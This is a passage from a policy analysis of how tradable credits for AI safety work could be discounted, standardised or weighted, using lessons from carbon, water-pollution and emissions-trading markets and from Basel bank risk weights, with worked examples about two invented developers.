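| Dangerous-capability evaluations, audited | 50,000 | 0.9 | 45,000 |
| Training from human feedback, audited | 40,000 | 0.3 | 12,000 |
| Interpretability, not audited | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 62,000 |

A second accepting body with a better opinion of training from human feedback might use a factor of 0.6 for it and count 74,000 units in total. The two bodies don't have to settle their disagreement before Birch can use its units.

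Discounts also make low-quality units less attractive. If the $18 carbon credit in the earlier example counted as 0.8 tonnes, buyers would pay $22.50 per counted tonne and choose the $20 credit instead.

### Multiplying three discounts

An accepting body can have three separate reasons to discount a unit:

factor = m × v × a

Here m is the share of reported hours that actually took place, which allows for measurement error; v is the safety value of an hour compared with a reference, such as an hour of dangerous-capability evaluation; and a is the share of the work that is additional.

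If m is 0.9, v is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the factor is 0.27, so three discounts, none of them extreme, together remove almost three quarters of the claim. A developer would need to submit about 370,000 units to meet an obligation of 100,000.

Multiplying the discounts is only right if value and additionality are unrelated. Suppose half of a developer's 100 hours are ordinary product training relabelled as safety work. These hours have no safety value, and the developer would have run them anyway. The other half are new and fully valuable. Value (v) and additionality (a) are then both 0.5, so the formula gives 25 hours of credit, although 50 hours deserve it.

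Suppose instead that the developer had already planned the valuable half and added 50 hours of worthless routine tests to earn credits. The formula still counts 25 hours, even though the scheme has produced no useful work. This case is more worrying because a developer that only wanted credits would add cheap routine tests. An assessor can avoid both errors by first working out which hours are additional and then valuing only those.

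Cautious estimates also compound when the discounts are multiplied. If the best estimates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the combined factor is 0.378. If three assessors each subtract 0.1 to be safe, it falls to 0.24, more than a third lower. It would be better if each assessor gave a best estimate and the accepting body applied one safety margin at the end.

A uniform discount for additionality can also become inaccurate because it changes which work developers submit. Suppose half of all safety work is additional, so an accepting body applies a factor of 0.5 to everyone. If new work costs $10 an hour, each counted unit costs $20 to produce, while work the developer had already planned costs nothing extra. If counted units sell for $15, developers will submit only planned work. None of that work is additional, so the 0.5 factor gives it too much credit, even though the factor was right on average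 before the scheme began.

### Caution points in opposite directions

When a developer's figures are in doubt, a cautious regulator should lower the amount of safety work it credits and raise the amount of compute use it counts. Suppose a developer reports 20 million hours of safety work and 58 million of capabilities R&D, and an auditor thinks either figure could be wrong by 10%. The regulator would credit 18 million hours of safety work and count 63.8 million hours of capabilities R&D. If the limit on capabilities R&D were 60 million hours, the developer would be over it.

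If the regulator instead took 10% off both figures, it would count only 52.2 million hours of capabilities R&D, and the developer could run more of it because its records were poor. Adjusting the two figures in opposite directions gives the developer a reason to keep better records for both.

Credits for unused compute are especially sensitive to uncertainty about use. If a developer has a limit of 100 million hours and reports using 90 million, it can claim 10 million credits. Raising the reported figure by 5% to allow for uncertainty gives 94.5 million hours, which leaves 5.5 million credits, a 45% reduction.

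These cautious figures are useful for testing compliance, but they are deliberately biased, so the registry should also keep the best estimates for anyone who wants to know how much safety work developers are doing.

### Risk-weighted compute permits

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, proposes adjusting the number of permits a developer needs. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability, and cap the compute available for them. Developers would obtain tradable permits, and independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier for each developer:

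permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each plan a training run of 40 million H100e-hours. Evaluators are impressed by Alder's safeguards and give it a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 32 million permits. Birch gets a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 60 million. If permits cost $1 each, Birch pays $28 million more than Alder for the same amount of training. Birch would save money by adopting any safeguards that cost less than $28 million and brought its multiplier down to 0.8.

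A discount on a safety credit changes how much the credit is worth when a developer hands it in, while Christoph's multiplier changes how much the developer owes. The multiplier should therefore rise with doubt, and the credit's discount factor should fall. The permits stay interchangeable, so Birch can buy Alder's spare permits at face value without asking where they came from.

A developer could earn credits for 10 million hours of safety research even if it learned nothing, but it would get a lower multiplier only if it convinced the evaluators that its safeguards were stronger or the risk of misuse was lower.

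The multiplier also means that a cap on permits doesn't fix the total amount of compute. With 300 million permits, developers could run 300 million hours if every multiplier were 1, but 375 million if every multiplier were 0.8. If each hour really carried 20% less risk, the total risk would be unchanged. But if the evaluators were just lenient, developers would run 25% more high-stakes training with no improvement in safety. To cap compute itself, a regulator would have to keep the average multiplier, weighted by compute, at 1.

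The multiplier brings back the subjective judgements involved in regulating what models can do. Christoph presents compute as a physical quantity that avoids those judgements, but this is true only of the hours. Evaluators also can't test a model before the developer trains it. They could judge the developer's security and its previous model, then correct the permit requirement after training.

Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that developers could split their workloads to avoid the rules. For example, if the threshold were 12 million hours, a developer could divide a 40-million-hour run into four 10-million-hour runs and need no permits unless someone connected the runs. He proposes random audits and escalating penalties, and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none.

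The multiplier also needs a scale. Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes scoring AI systems on 13 weighted dimensions. Training compute makes up only 7% of the total, autonomy 11%, and deceptiveness and alignment with human values 8% each. The formula adds all the scores, so as written, a system gets a higher total for being well aligned and also for being deceptive. Watson calls the total a capability score, but it would make a poor risk multiplier unless the alignment scale were reversed. It is also unclear why autonomy should have a weight of 11% rather than 20%.

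### Trading ratios in water-quality markets

American water regulators have long had to compare pollution cuts they can measure with cuts they can only estimate. A sewage works is a *point source*, because its waste leaves through a pipe, where the operator can measure it. Farmland is a *nonpoint source*, because rain washes fertiliser off whole fields. A sewage works that exceeds its limit may be able to pay farmers to reduce their pollution instead, but regulators usually have to estimate that reduction with a model.

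Water pollution trading programmes account for uncertainty in estimated reductions by using a *trading ratio*. At 2:1, a sewage works has to buy two pounds of estimated nitrogen reductions for each pound it wants to offset, which is the same as multiplying each purchased pound by 0.5. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Offset and Trading Programs* (2014), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) memo about the Chesapeake Bay, recommends at least 2:1 for most nonpoint sources and at least 1:1 for point sources. The EPA reviewed more than 20 American programmes and found that 2:1 was the most common ratio for uncertainty, though some used ratios as high as 4:1. Economists still disagree about the right ratio, according to NEIWPCC (2021), a commission that works on water pollution in New England and New York.

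The memo allows a ratio as low as 1:1 if a farm measures its pollution about as well as a sewage works does and operates as consistently. Suppose a sewage works needs to offset 1,000 pounds of nitrogen and reductions cost $5 a pound. It pays $10,000 at 2:1 but only $5,000 at 1:1, which leaves up to $5,000 for monitoring equipment. If the farm then measures a smaller reduction than expected, there are no credits for the shortfall. If it measures a larger one, it can sell more credits.

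EPA also distinguishes monitoring from verification. An inspector can verify that a farmer planted a strip of trees beside a river without knowing how much nitrogen the trees kept out of the water. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a developer spent 100,000 hours on interpretability without knowing whether the work made any model safer. Better chip logs would justify reducing the discount for measurement error, but not the discount for doubtful safety value.

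The agency thinks verification is a better way to deal with credits that never materialise than an uncertainty ratio, and it holds the buyer responsible for meeting its permit. An AI scheme should treat fabricated reports the same way, because a developer that invented 1,000 hours would still gain 500 units after a 50% discount.

Some other ratios in water programmes adjust for how far pollution travels or for different forms of the same pollutant, and a *retirement ratio* sets aside part of each trade to make the water cleaner. The research organisation EPRI calculates factors for each location in its Ohio River Basin project instead of applying one ratio everywhere, as EPRI's *Ratios and Uncertainty* explains. This is more accurate but takes more work than applying 2:1 to everyone.

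The water precedent supports discounting for uncertainty but offers less guidance on who should apply the discount. Under the Chesapeake memo, states can apply the ratio when a credit is created or when someone sells it. A state that applies it at creation is close to using a common standard. The agency chose 2:1 partly because a higher ratio might discourage trading, so the ratio is a compromise rather than a measurement of the uncertainty.

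### How an exchange rate can change total emissions

Governments can link two emissions trading (cap-and-trade) systems by letting companies in one use permits from the other. If one system has stricter rules, its government may not want to treat the other's permits as equal to its own. *Restricted linking of emissions trading systems* (Lazarus, Lee and colleagues, 2017) examines three alternatives: quotas on foreign permits, exchange rates and discount rates.

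An exchange rate works in both directions. *Options for Restricted Linking* (Lazarus, Schneider and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three permits from one system, here called South, equal one permit from another, here called North. If a company in North uses three South permits to emit one extra tonne, South has to emit three tonnes less, so total emissions fall by two tonnes. But if a company in South uses one North permit to emit three extra tonnes, North has to emit only one tonne less, so total emissions rise by two tonnes.

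Companies will trade in whichever direction saves them money. Quemin and de Perthuis (2018), in *Transitional Restricted Linkage Between Emissions Trading Schemes*, work out the result for two systems that each have to cut the same amount. The extra amount that North emits is

x = (P_N − r × P_S) / (c_N + r² × c_S)

P_N and P_S are the permit prices in North and South before linking, and r is the number of South permits that equal one North permit. c_N and c_S are the rates at which the cost of cutting another tonne rises in North and South. When North emits x more tonnes, South emits r × x fewer, so total emissions change by x × (1 − r).

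Suppose each system has to cut 10 million tonnes, and permits cost $40 in North and $10 in South before linking. Then c_N is 4 and c_S is 1, in dollars per million tonnes. The changes are in millions of tonnes:

| South permits per North permit, r | North's emissions | South's emissions | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8.2 | −4.1 | +4.1 |
| 1 | +6.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
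| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +2.5 |

Linking reduces total emissions only if the exchange rate is between 1 and 4, where 4 is the ratio of the two original prices. The reduction is largest at 2, the square root of that ratio. Above 4, the direction of trade reverses, so companies make cuts in North, where they are more expensive, and total emissions still rise.

A regulator could easily pick the wrong rate, because it has to predict what prices would be without the link. In this example, a rate of 3 would reduce emissions by 1.5 million tonnes. But if a new technology then halved the cost of cutting emissions in North, the same rate would increase them by 1.8 million tonnes. Lazarus and colleagues warn that regulators would find it hard to detect and correct such a mistake, partly because companies typically hand in their permits only once a year.

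A discount rate avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be symmetrical. North can count South's permits at half their value without South having to count North's at double. If neither government counts a foreign permit as more than one of its own, no trade can increase total emissions. The research institute SEI reports that discount rates can reduce emissions further as companies import more permits. But discounting makes permits less interchangeable, so the market gains less from linking.

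An AI scheme would face the same choice. Suppose regulator A counts regulator B's safety units at half, and B counts A's units at double. A developer under B could then replace 2,000 hours of its own safety work with 1,000 hours done under A, and total safety work would fall by 1,000 hours. Accepting bodies should therefore be free to discount each other's units, but not to count them at more than face value.

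There is little practical experience with these discounts. Quemin and de Perthuis found that no government had used an exchange rate for pollutants such as carbon dioxide, which do the same damage wherever they are emitted. France did apply a 10% discount to one type of offset credit. Burtraw, Munnings and colleagues (2017), in *Linking Carbon Markets with Different Initial Conditions*, simulated a link between California and a group of northeastern states, including a scenario with an exchange rate of three to one, but a simulation can't show how governments would behave.

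*Networking Carbon Markets* (Macinante, 2016) describes a more general solution that the World Bank's Networked Carbon Markets initiative explored. Assessors would give each type of unit a *mitigation value* to account for differences between the systems. A regulator could then decide separately how much the unit should count towards compliance. In an AI scheme, this would let technical experts assess the safety work while each accepting body kept control over its own factors.

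### Do separate assessors agree?

Banking offers better evidence on whether independent assessors reach similar answers. A bank must hold *capital*, money from its owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to its *risk-weighted assets*. A $100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50 million, so a bank with a 10% capital ratio holds $5 million against it. Many large banks estimate these weights with their own models, under rules from the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors.

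For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions assessed the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies as borrowers. Each bank estimated how likely a borrower was to default, and most also estimated how much of the loan they would lose if it did. The banks gave figures only for borrowers to which they had lent or were otherwise exposed, so they used most of these estimates in practice.

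The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss after a default was 25 to 35 percentage points wide. One bank might expect to lose 20% of a loan after a default and another 50%, which would make the second bank's expected loss two and a half times as large.

The Committee then estimated how using the median risk weights would affect 32 banks that all reported a capital ratio of 10%. The ratio would have stayed within one percentage point of that figure for 22 of them, but some outliers would have moved by as much as two points. These changes understate the disagreement about individual loans, because the calculation changed the weights on only part of each bank's assets. If the reweighted loans made up 40% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a fall in its capital ratio from 10% to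 8% would mean that the median weights were more than 60% higher than the bank's own.

In a wider analysis of more than 100 banks, the Basel Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights to real differences in what the banks owned. It also cautioned that nobody knows the true risk and that an outlying estimate could be correct. The borrowers on the shared list rarely default, so banks had little data and sometimes relied on expert judgement. Some also gave lower default estimates to borrowers from their own region. In a later study of trading positions, the Basel Committee (2013) found that banks typically disagreed more about more complex positions.

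AI assessors would have even less data than banks, since nobody can count how many catastrophes a safety project has prevented. They might agree that testing a new model for deception is worth more than repeating an old test, but to set discounts they would have to decide how much more. However, banks can save money by choosing low risk weights, while accepting bodies needn't have such a direct interest in generous factors. The Basel results therefore suggest that AI regulators could disagree about levels of risk, but they don't predict by how much.

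### What banking regulators changed

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) quotes Stefan Ingves, then the Committee's chairman, as saying that the variation "warrants further attention". In December 2017, the Committee's oversight body agreed reforms to restore the credibility of risk-weighted assets and make banks easier to compare. The main safeguard is the *output floor*, which stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*). Banks must also publish that standard figure.

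If the standard method gives $100 billion and a bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* (2017) says the floor limits the potential saving to 27.5%. This keeps some of the advantage of a detailed assessment but limits how far a bank can fall below the common standard. Models can still give different results, and a bank whose models give $75 billion is unaffected.

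The floor took years to put into practice. The reforms were due to start in 2022, but the Committee postponed them by a year because of the pandemic and allowed a five-year transition for the floor. The Basel Committee (2025) reports that the floor was in effect in about 80% of its member jurisdictions by autumn 2025. The UK postponed its start until January 2027, JD Supra reports. The US rules were still a proposal in March 2026. Unlike the EU and UK rules, they would not apply the floor to market risk, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

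An AI scheme could include a similar limit from the start. Suppose the published standard factor for a type of work is 0.5, so a developer needs two units to meet one unit of its obligation. With a floor of 72.5%, an accepting body could reduce that requirement to no less than 1.45 units, a factor of at most 0.69. The body could still require more than two units if it had doubts.

### Flexibility and its costs

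The best argument for discounts is that accepting bodies could start without first agreeing on what counts as safety work. A common standard might take years to negotiate, and AI could change a lot in that time. Each body could also leave more easily if it lost confidence in the units. SEI sees similar advantages in restricted links between carbon markets, which let governments keep more control over their own systems.

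A discount scheme can also be a step towards a common standard. In the model of Quemin and de Perthuis, both governments are better off if they later replace the most effective exchange rate with one-for-one trading and tighten South's cap by the amount the exchange rate had saved. An AI scheme could similarly start with different factors and then harmonise the ones that accepting bodies already largely agree on.

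An accepting body can also revise its factors quickly. If it discovers that a type of safety test is unreliable, it can lower the factor for units that developers haven't used yet, without cancelling any. But a developer that buys a million units when the factor is 0.6 expects them to count as 600,000. If the factor then falls to 0.4, it needs another 500,000 units to reach the same total. This risk may make developers reluctant to buy units or start long projects.

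The accepting body could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a factor for a year after issue, except in cases of fraud. This would delay corrections, so some units would stay overvalued for up to a year. That seems acceptable for modest errors, but a longer guarantee would lose much of the advantage of discounts.

Developers also benefit immediately from providing better evidence. If auditing raises a factor from 0.6 to 1 and counted units sell for $5, an audit of a million units is worth $2 million to the developer. Under a pass-or-fail standard, a developer that has already passed gets no such reward.

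The same freedom to set factors lets an accepting body favour particular companies. It could give a high factor to the kind of research that a local developer does, and the favouritism would be hard to prove. Publishing the factors and the reasons for them would help, as would a right to appeal. The body could also assess work without knowing which developer had done it, although there are so few leading developers that assessors might guess.

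Pressure to be lenient is harder to deal with. If developers can choose between two industry groups, they will prefer the one with the higher factors, so a strict group may lose members. Governments might also set risk multipliers low to attract large training runs. A limit like the output floor would restrict this competition, but only if the accepting bodies agreed on the limit and on a standard factor to apply it to. That would require some of the prior agreement that discounts were supposed to avoid.

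## The two schemes applied to the same claims

Suppose Alder claims 1 million H100e-hours of safety work, and an auditor has confirmed that the hours took place. Birch claims 1.5 million, which nobody has audited. Both companies and all the figures are invented.

Under a common standard, the issuing body finds that 60% of Alder's hours meet its definition of safety work, so it issues Alder 600,000 credits. Birch gets no credits until an auditor has checked its claim. This is harsh if Birch is honest, but Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

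Under a discount scheme, both developers register all their hours, and two accepting bodies count them differently. The first applies a factor of 0.6 to Alder's units and 0.3 to Birch's, because it halves the factor for unaudited work. The second applies 0.5 to both, perhaps because it has little faith in audits.

| | Alder | Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours claimed | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,500,000 |
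| Common standard, before Birch's audit | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| First accepting body | 600,000 | 450,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Second accepting body | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Each developer picks its body | 600,000 | 750,000 | 1,350,000 |

Alder ranks ahead of Birch at the first body but behind it at the second. If the developers can choose between the bodies, as they could between two industry groups, Birch will submit its units to the second and Alder will stay with the first. The total is then 1.35 million, more than either body would have counted by itself.

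Developers that owe units to both bodies can get a similar result by trading. The first body counts one of Alder's units as much as two of Birch's, but the second counts them equally. Suppose Alder swaps 500,000 of its units for 750,000 of Birch's. Birch submits Alder's units to the first body, which counts them as 300,000, whereas Birch's own units would have counted as 225,000. Alder submits Birch's units to the second body, which counts them as 375,000, whereas Alder's own units would have counted as 250,000. The counted total rises by 200,000, although nobody has done more research.

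### When the two schemes agree

Let n_j be the number of hours a developer has with label j, such as "interpretability, audited". If the common standard issues q_j credits for each of those hours, and an accepting body in the discount scheme counts each one as f_j, then

credits issued = Σ q_j × n_j

units counted = Σ f_j × n_j

The totals are equal for every developer if and only if f_j = q_j for every label. If the factors for a label differed, a developer with hours under only that label would have two different totals. The same reasoning applies to each accepting body and each date on which a developer might submit its units. The schemes therefore give the same result when every accepting body uses the same published factor for each unit and never revises it. They then differ only in when the conversion takes place. A unit with a factor of 0.6 would trade at 60% of the price of a full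 credit.

An audit of Birch's work is compatible with this condition because it changes the label on Birch's units without changing the factor for any label.

The labels also have to be as detailed as the standard's screening. Alder's total is 600,000 both under the common standard and at the first accepting body, but the standard counts 600,000 of its hours in full and excludes the other 400,000, while the first body counts every hour as 0.6. If Alder adds 100,000 hours of work that fails the standard's definition, it gets no more credits from the issuing body but another 60,000 counted units from the first accepting body. This gives Alder an incentive to add such work, and the two totals will no longer match if it does.

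### When factors differ or change

When schemes use different factors, developers can shop around, as Birch did. The factors may differ because of self-interest as well as honest disagreement about quality. In Quemin and de Perthuis's model of two governments linking their carbon markets, one would want the lowest possible exchange rate and the other the highest if the governments cared only about the savings from trade.

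Announcing a lower factor in advance gives developers time to submit units at the old one. Suppose the second body announces in May that it will count unaudited units at 0.3 from July. Birch submits everything in June and still gets 750,000, so the cut affects only later units. A cut without notice would apply to Birch's existing units, but it would also hurt anyone who had already bought some of them.

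Secret factors would mainly damage trade. A buyer who thinks factors of 0.3 and 0.5 are equally likely will pay for 0.4 at most. Anyone who knows their units count as 0.5 will then submit them instead of selling, so buyers should suspect that the units on sale count as 0.3.

### Who has to agree beforehand

The organisers of a common standard need agreement on chip weights, audits and what counts as safety work before anyone can issue a credit. Judging by carbon markets, reaching agreement could take a long time. Most governments with an emissions trading system have held talks about linking it to another, according to Quemin and de Perthuis, but few links exist so far.

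An attempt to link the Australian and EU carbon markets also suggests that the weaker side makes the concessions. In mid-2012, Australia and the European Commission agreed that Australian companies could first use EU permits, and that the link would work in both directions three years later. Only Australia was expected to change its rules, because Europe had more political weight, and it committed to gradually scrapping its price floor and ceiling to fit the EU system. The project stalled when Australia repealed its carbon pricing system in mid-2014. A common standard for AI could similarly end up as the rules of whichever government hosts the most important developers.

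Under a discount scheme, the second body could start counting Birch's units while the first was still arguing about audits, as long as both bodies used the same registry.

Agreeing on a standard also doesn't guarantee a working market. ICVCM (2026), the council behind the Core Carbon Principles, acknowledges that its global quality threshold isn't meant to provide everything carbon credits need to attract large-scale investment. It lists better infrastructure and clearer prices among what is still missing.

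### Who pays for a worthless unit

Suppose Birch passes an audit and sells 100,000 credits to Alder, which uses them to exceed a limit on capabilities R&D. A whistleblower then proves that Birch never did the safety work. Under a common standard, Alder has done 100,000 extra hours of capabilities R&D with no corresponding safety work. If an accepting body had counted each credit as 0.5, the credits would have covered only 50,000 hours, halving the damage. But honest developers' credits would also have lost half their value.

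Either scheme still needs a rule for replacing the missing work. California and Quebec chose different rules for carbon offsets, as the research institute Resources for the Future explains. In California, a company has to replace any offset it bought that the regulator later invalidates. Quebec decided to keep a pool of spare offsets as replacements. Californian companies objected that they lacked the expertise to judge offsets, which the state had already paid to assess. The counterargument is that buyers who bear the loss have a reason to check what they buy.

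The environmental group EDF considers California's rule a success. EDF's *California's experience with buyer liability* (2020) counts 107,822 invalidated credits under the rule, or 0.3% of 35 million, and finds that prices stayed stable through three investigations. But the regulator was investigating whether the projects had broken other environmental rules, such as pollution permits, not whether they had reduced emissions, so we can't infer much from the low figure about how many of the credits were worthless. Probst and colleagues, for example, found no significant reductions from American forest management projects.

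Making buyers liable also weakens the main advantage of a common standard, because they have to care where a credit came from. Some Californian sellers offered "Golden" offsets and promised to replace any that the regulator invalidated. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Invalidation Risk Still Shadows California Offsets Market* puts the premium for these at 12–13%. Buyers were in effect applying their own discount to ordinary offsets, even though the regulator counted both kinds in full. The premium was much higher than the eventual invalidation rate of 0.3%, but buyers couldn't know that rate when they paid, and a replacement might have cost more than the original.

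A pool keeps credits interchangeable because the buyer never bears the loss. The World Bank's *Design Options for an International Carbon Asset Reserve for the World* (2015) explores a shared reserve across several carbon markets and emphasises the benefits of large-scale risk pooling. Those benefits would be much smaller with only a few AI developers. If five developers each issued a fifth of the credits and one turned out to have fabricated all its work, the pool would need to replace 20% of the supply. It seems better to require Birch to replace its own false units, as long as it can afford to, and to keep the pool as a backup.

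### Adding new chips

Under a common standard, hours on a new chip can't earn credits until the issuing body has given the chip a weight. If the chip goes on sale in January and the body sets its weight in July, a developer that does 100,000 hours of safety work on it in between has to wait until July for the credits.

Accepting bodies that set their own weights could act within days. But if one chose 2.5 and another chose 8, as the two measures in the earlier examples would suggest, they would count the same work as 250,000 and 800,000 H100e-hours respectively, before considering its safety value.

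The issuing body can avoid most of the delay by using a provisional weight. It could start with 2, the lowest weight it considers plausible, and issue 200,000 credits immediately. If the final weight is 2.5, it issues another 50,000 in July. Because it started low, it doesn't have to cancel any credits. Speed is therefore a weak argument for letting each accepting body weight chips separately.

### What an audit is worth

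Suppose an audit would confirm all of Birch's hours and show that 60% of them meet the common standard. Birch would go from zero to 900,000 credits. At $5 per credit, the audit would bring in $4.5 million, so Birch would almost certainly pay for one. Better evidence after that would earn it no more credits.

At the first accepting body, the audit would raise Birch's factor from 0.3 to 0.6 and add 450,000 counted units, worth $2.25 million. The second body would still use 0.5, so the audit would be worth nothing there. The second body's leniency also weakens Birch's incentive to get the audit for the first. Birch can get 750,000 counted units at the second body without an audit, so getting 900,000 at the first is worth only $750,000 more. If the audit costs $1 million, Birch won't pay for it.

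Buyers may reward quality even when every credit has the same face value. MSCI's *2025 State of Integrity in the Global Carbon-Credit Market* (2025) finds that credit use continues to shift towards higher-rated projects and that demand for high-quality projects exceeds supply. MSCI rates carbon projects, so it benefits when buyers care about ratings. Companies that buy offsets voluntarily also worry more about embarrassment than a developer buying credits to satisfy a regulator would.

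### Favouritism and honest disagreement

An issuing body could favour Birch by defining safety work to fit the research Birch already does. Every accepting body would have to honour the extra credits, so other governments, as well as Alder, would have reason to object. In a discount scheme, the second body could favour Birch without anyone's consent. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.7 would add 300,000 counted units, worth $1.5 million at the same price.

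Such favouritism is hard to prove partly because honest assessors can also disagree widely. Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims* describes a forest project in the Amazon that received a high rating from one agency, Sylvera (Tier 1), and low ratings from two others, Calyx (D) and BeZero (C). The agencies use different scales, so the gap cannot be measured exactly, but a buyer would have received opposite advice depending on which agency it asked.

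The ratings come from Perspectives Climate Group's *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (2023), which the campaign group Carbon Market Watch commissioned. The study describes the lack of an accepted, detailed definition of credit quality as a fundamental problem for the market. Calyx Global (2026) adds that agencies group risks differently before scoring them. Calyx, for example, scores the risk that a project isn't additional separately from the risk that it received too many credits.

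AI accepting bodies could remove that source of disagreement by scoring the same list of components and publishing each score. A biased factor would then be easier to spot, though an assessor could still defend one by claiming to rate Birch's research unusually highly.

### A mixed design

A scheme could use common rules for measurement and registration but let each accepting body decide the safety value of the work. One organisation would set the chip weights, require an audit, remove hours that someone else had already claimed and register the rest as H100e-hours, with a label for the type of work. Each accepting body would then apply a single factor for the value of that type of work.

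If an audit confirms 1.2 million of Birch's 1.5 million hours, the first body applies 0.6 to both developers, since it had applied 0.3 to Birch's hours only because they were unaudited. It now counts 600,000 hours for Alder and 720,000 for Birch. The second body still applies 0.5 and counts 500,000 for Alder and 600,000 for Birch. Both bodies now put Birch ahead, because their rankings had differed over how to treat audits, which the common rules have settled.

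The ranking could still reverse if the bodies disagreed about the research. If Alder studied deception in new models while Birch ran routine tests, the first body might use a factor of 0.8 for Alder's work and 0.5 for Birch's. It would then count 800,000 hours for Alder and 600,000 for Birch, while the second body would still put Birch ahead. But both would start from the same 2.2 million audited hours, and a reader who disagreed with both could apply other factors to those hours.

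The common half of this design looks achievable. The United Nations advisers point out that operations per second, memory and the links between devices are measurable, and that few companies have the computing power involved. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) already covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI with one method. Its estimates are made from outside the companies, cover total compute and don't identify safety work, but they suggest that a common unit could be used before there is a treaty.

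It is harder to decide who should judge additionality, which is whether Alder would have done the work anyway. The answer doesn't depend on who accepts the units, so additionality belongs with the common rules, but agreeing on a baseline could be as difficult as agreeing on safety value. The organisers could start with a simple share of compute, which would give some credit to work developers had already planned. They could also leave additionality to each accepting body, but that would bring back much of the disagreement.

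The mixed design keeps several advantages of a common standard. A new chip needs only one weight, and Birch can't avoid an audit by finding a lenient body. Responsibility for bad units is also clearer, because the registry deals with hours that never happened and each accepting body is responsible for research it overvalued. Better evidence that a type of research works can still raise its factor, as in a discount scheme.

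The mixed design doesn't keep full fungibility, since a unit of deception research and a unit of routine testing would have different prices. It also does little about favouritism, because safety value is the factor that depends most on judgement, and developers would still submit units wherever that factor was highest. The design is better than leaving everything to discounts, but the accepting bodies would still need to publish their reasons and have a limit on how generous they could be.

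### Published comparisons

The closest published comparison appears to be the paper by Quemin and de Perthuis, which models unrestricted trading, exchange rates, quantity limits and border taxes on permits together. Unrestricted trading is the cheapest way to meet a given total. Quantity limits and border taxes lose some of the savings but leave total emissions unchanged, while exchange rates affect both the savings and the total. The paper doesn't rank the options, because the best choice depends on what the governments want.

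It also describes a 2016 proposal that closely resembles the mixed design. Emissions trading systems that met a set of entry requirements could "dock" at a shared platform and still discount each other's permits. But Quemin and de Perthuis mention the platform only as a possible application and don't model it, so we can't tell from their results whether the entry requirements would help.

*Networked Carbon Markets* (Sylvester, 2014) describes how independent agencies would set a unit's mitigation value for the World Bank's networking initiative. They would assess the risk that a programme misses its target, the risk that the government misses its own, and whether the target is a fair contribution to the global effort. A shared reserve and a platform for tracking trades would support the ratings. The plan was to be ready for small pilots from January 2016. In late 2018, Quemin and de Perthuis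 still described exchange rates for such a network as under consideration.

Christoph's proposal for risk-weighted AI permits includes part of the mixed design, since he suggests that coalitions could recognise each other's audits. He doesn't compare this with other arrangements.

Research on pollution markets gives reason for caution about relying on precise factors. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2019) examines a large American trading programme for pollution that does more harm in some places than in others. With perfect information, weighting emissions by the harm they cause would be better than trading them one for one. But when cutting pollution cost more than expected, one-for-one trading could produce a better overall result. Under an emissions tax, weighting by harm remained better even when costs differed from expectations.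 By analogy, safety-value factors might be less risky in a subsidy such as ARI's tax credit than in a market for tradable obligations.

The other finding comes from Los Angeles, where regulators designed a trading programme for pollution that causes ozone. Emissions near the coast did more harm because the wind carried them inland. The regulators considered setting trading ratios between parts of the city, but these were complicated to calculate and would have made the programme unworkable. Quemin and de Perthuis report that the regulators settled on two zones and allowed permits to move from the coast to inland areas but not the other way.

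An AI scheme could adopt the same kind of one-way rule. A developer could use deception research to meet an obligation for routine testing, but not the reverse. Accepting bodies would only have to agree on which is more valuable, not by how much. The banks in the Basel studies agreed more on rankings than on amounts. But a one-way rule blocks some worthwhile trades. Ten hours of routine testing might well be worth more than one hour of deception research, but the developer couldn't make that exchange.
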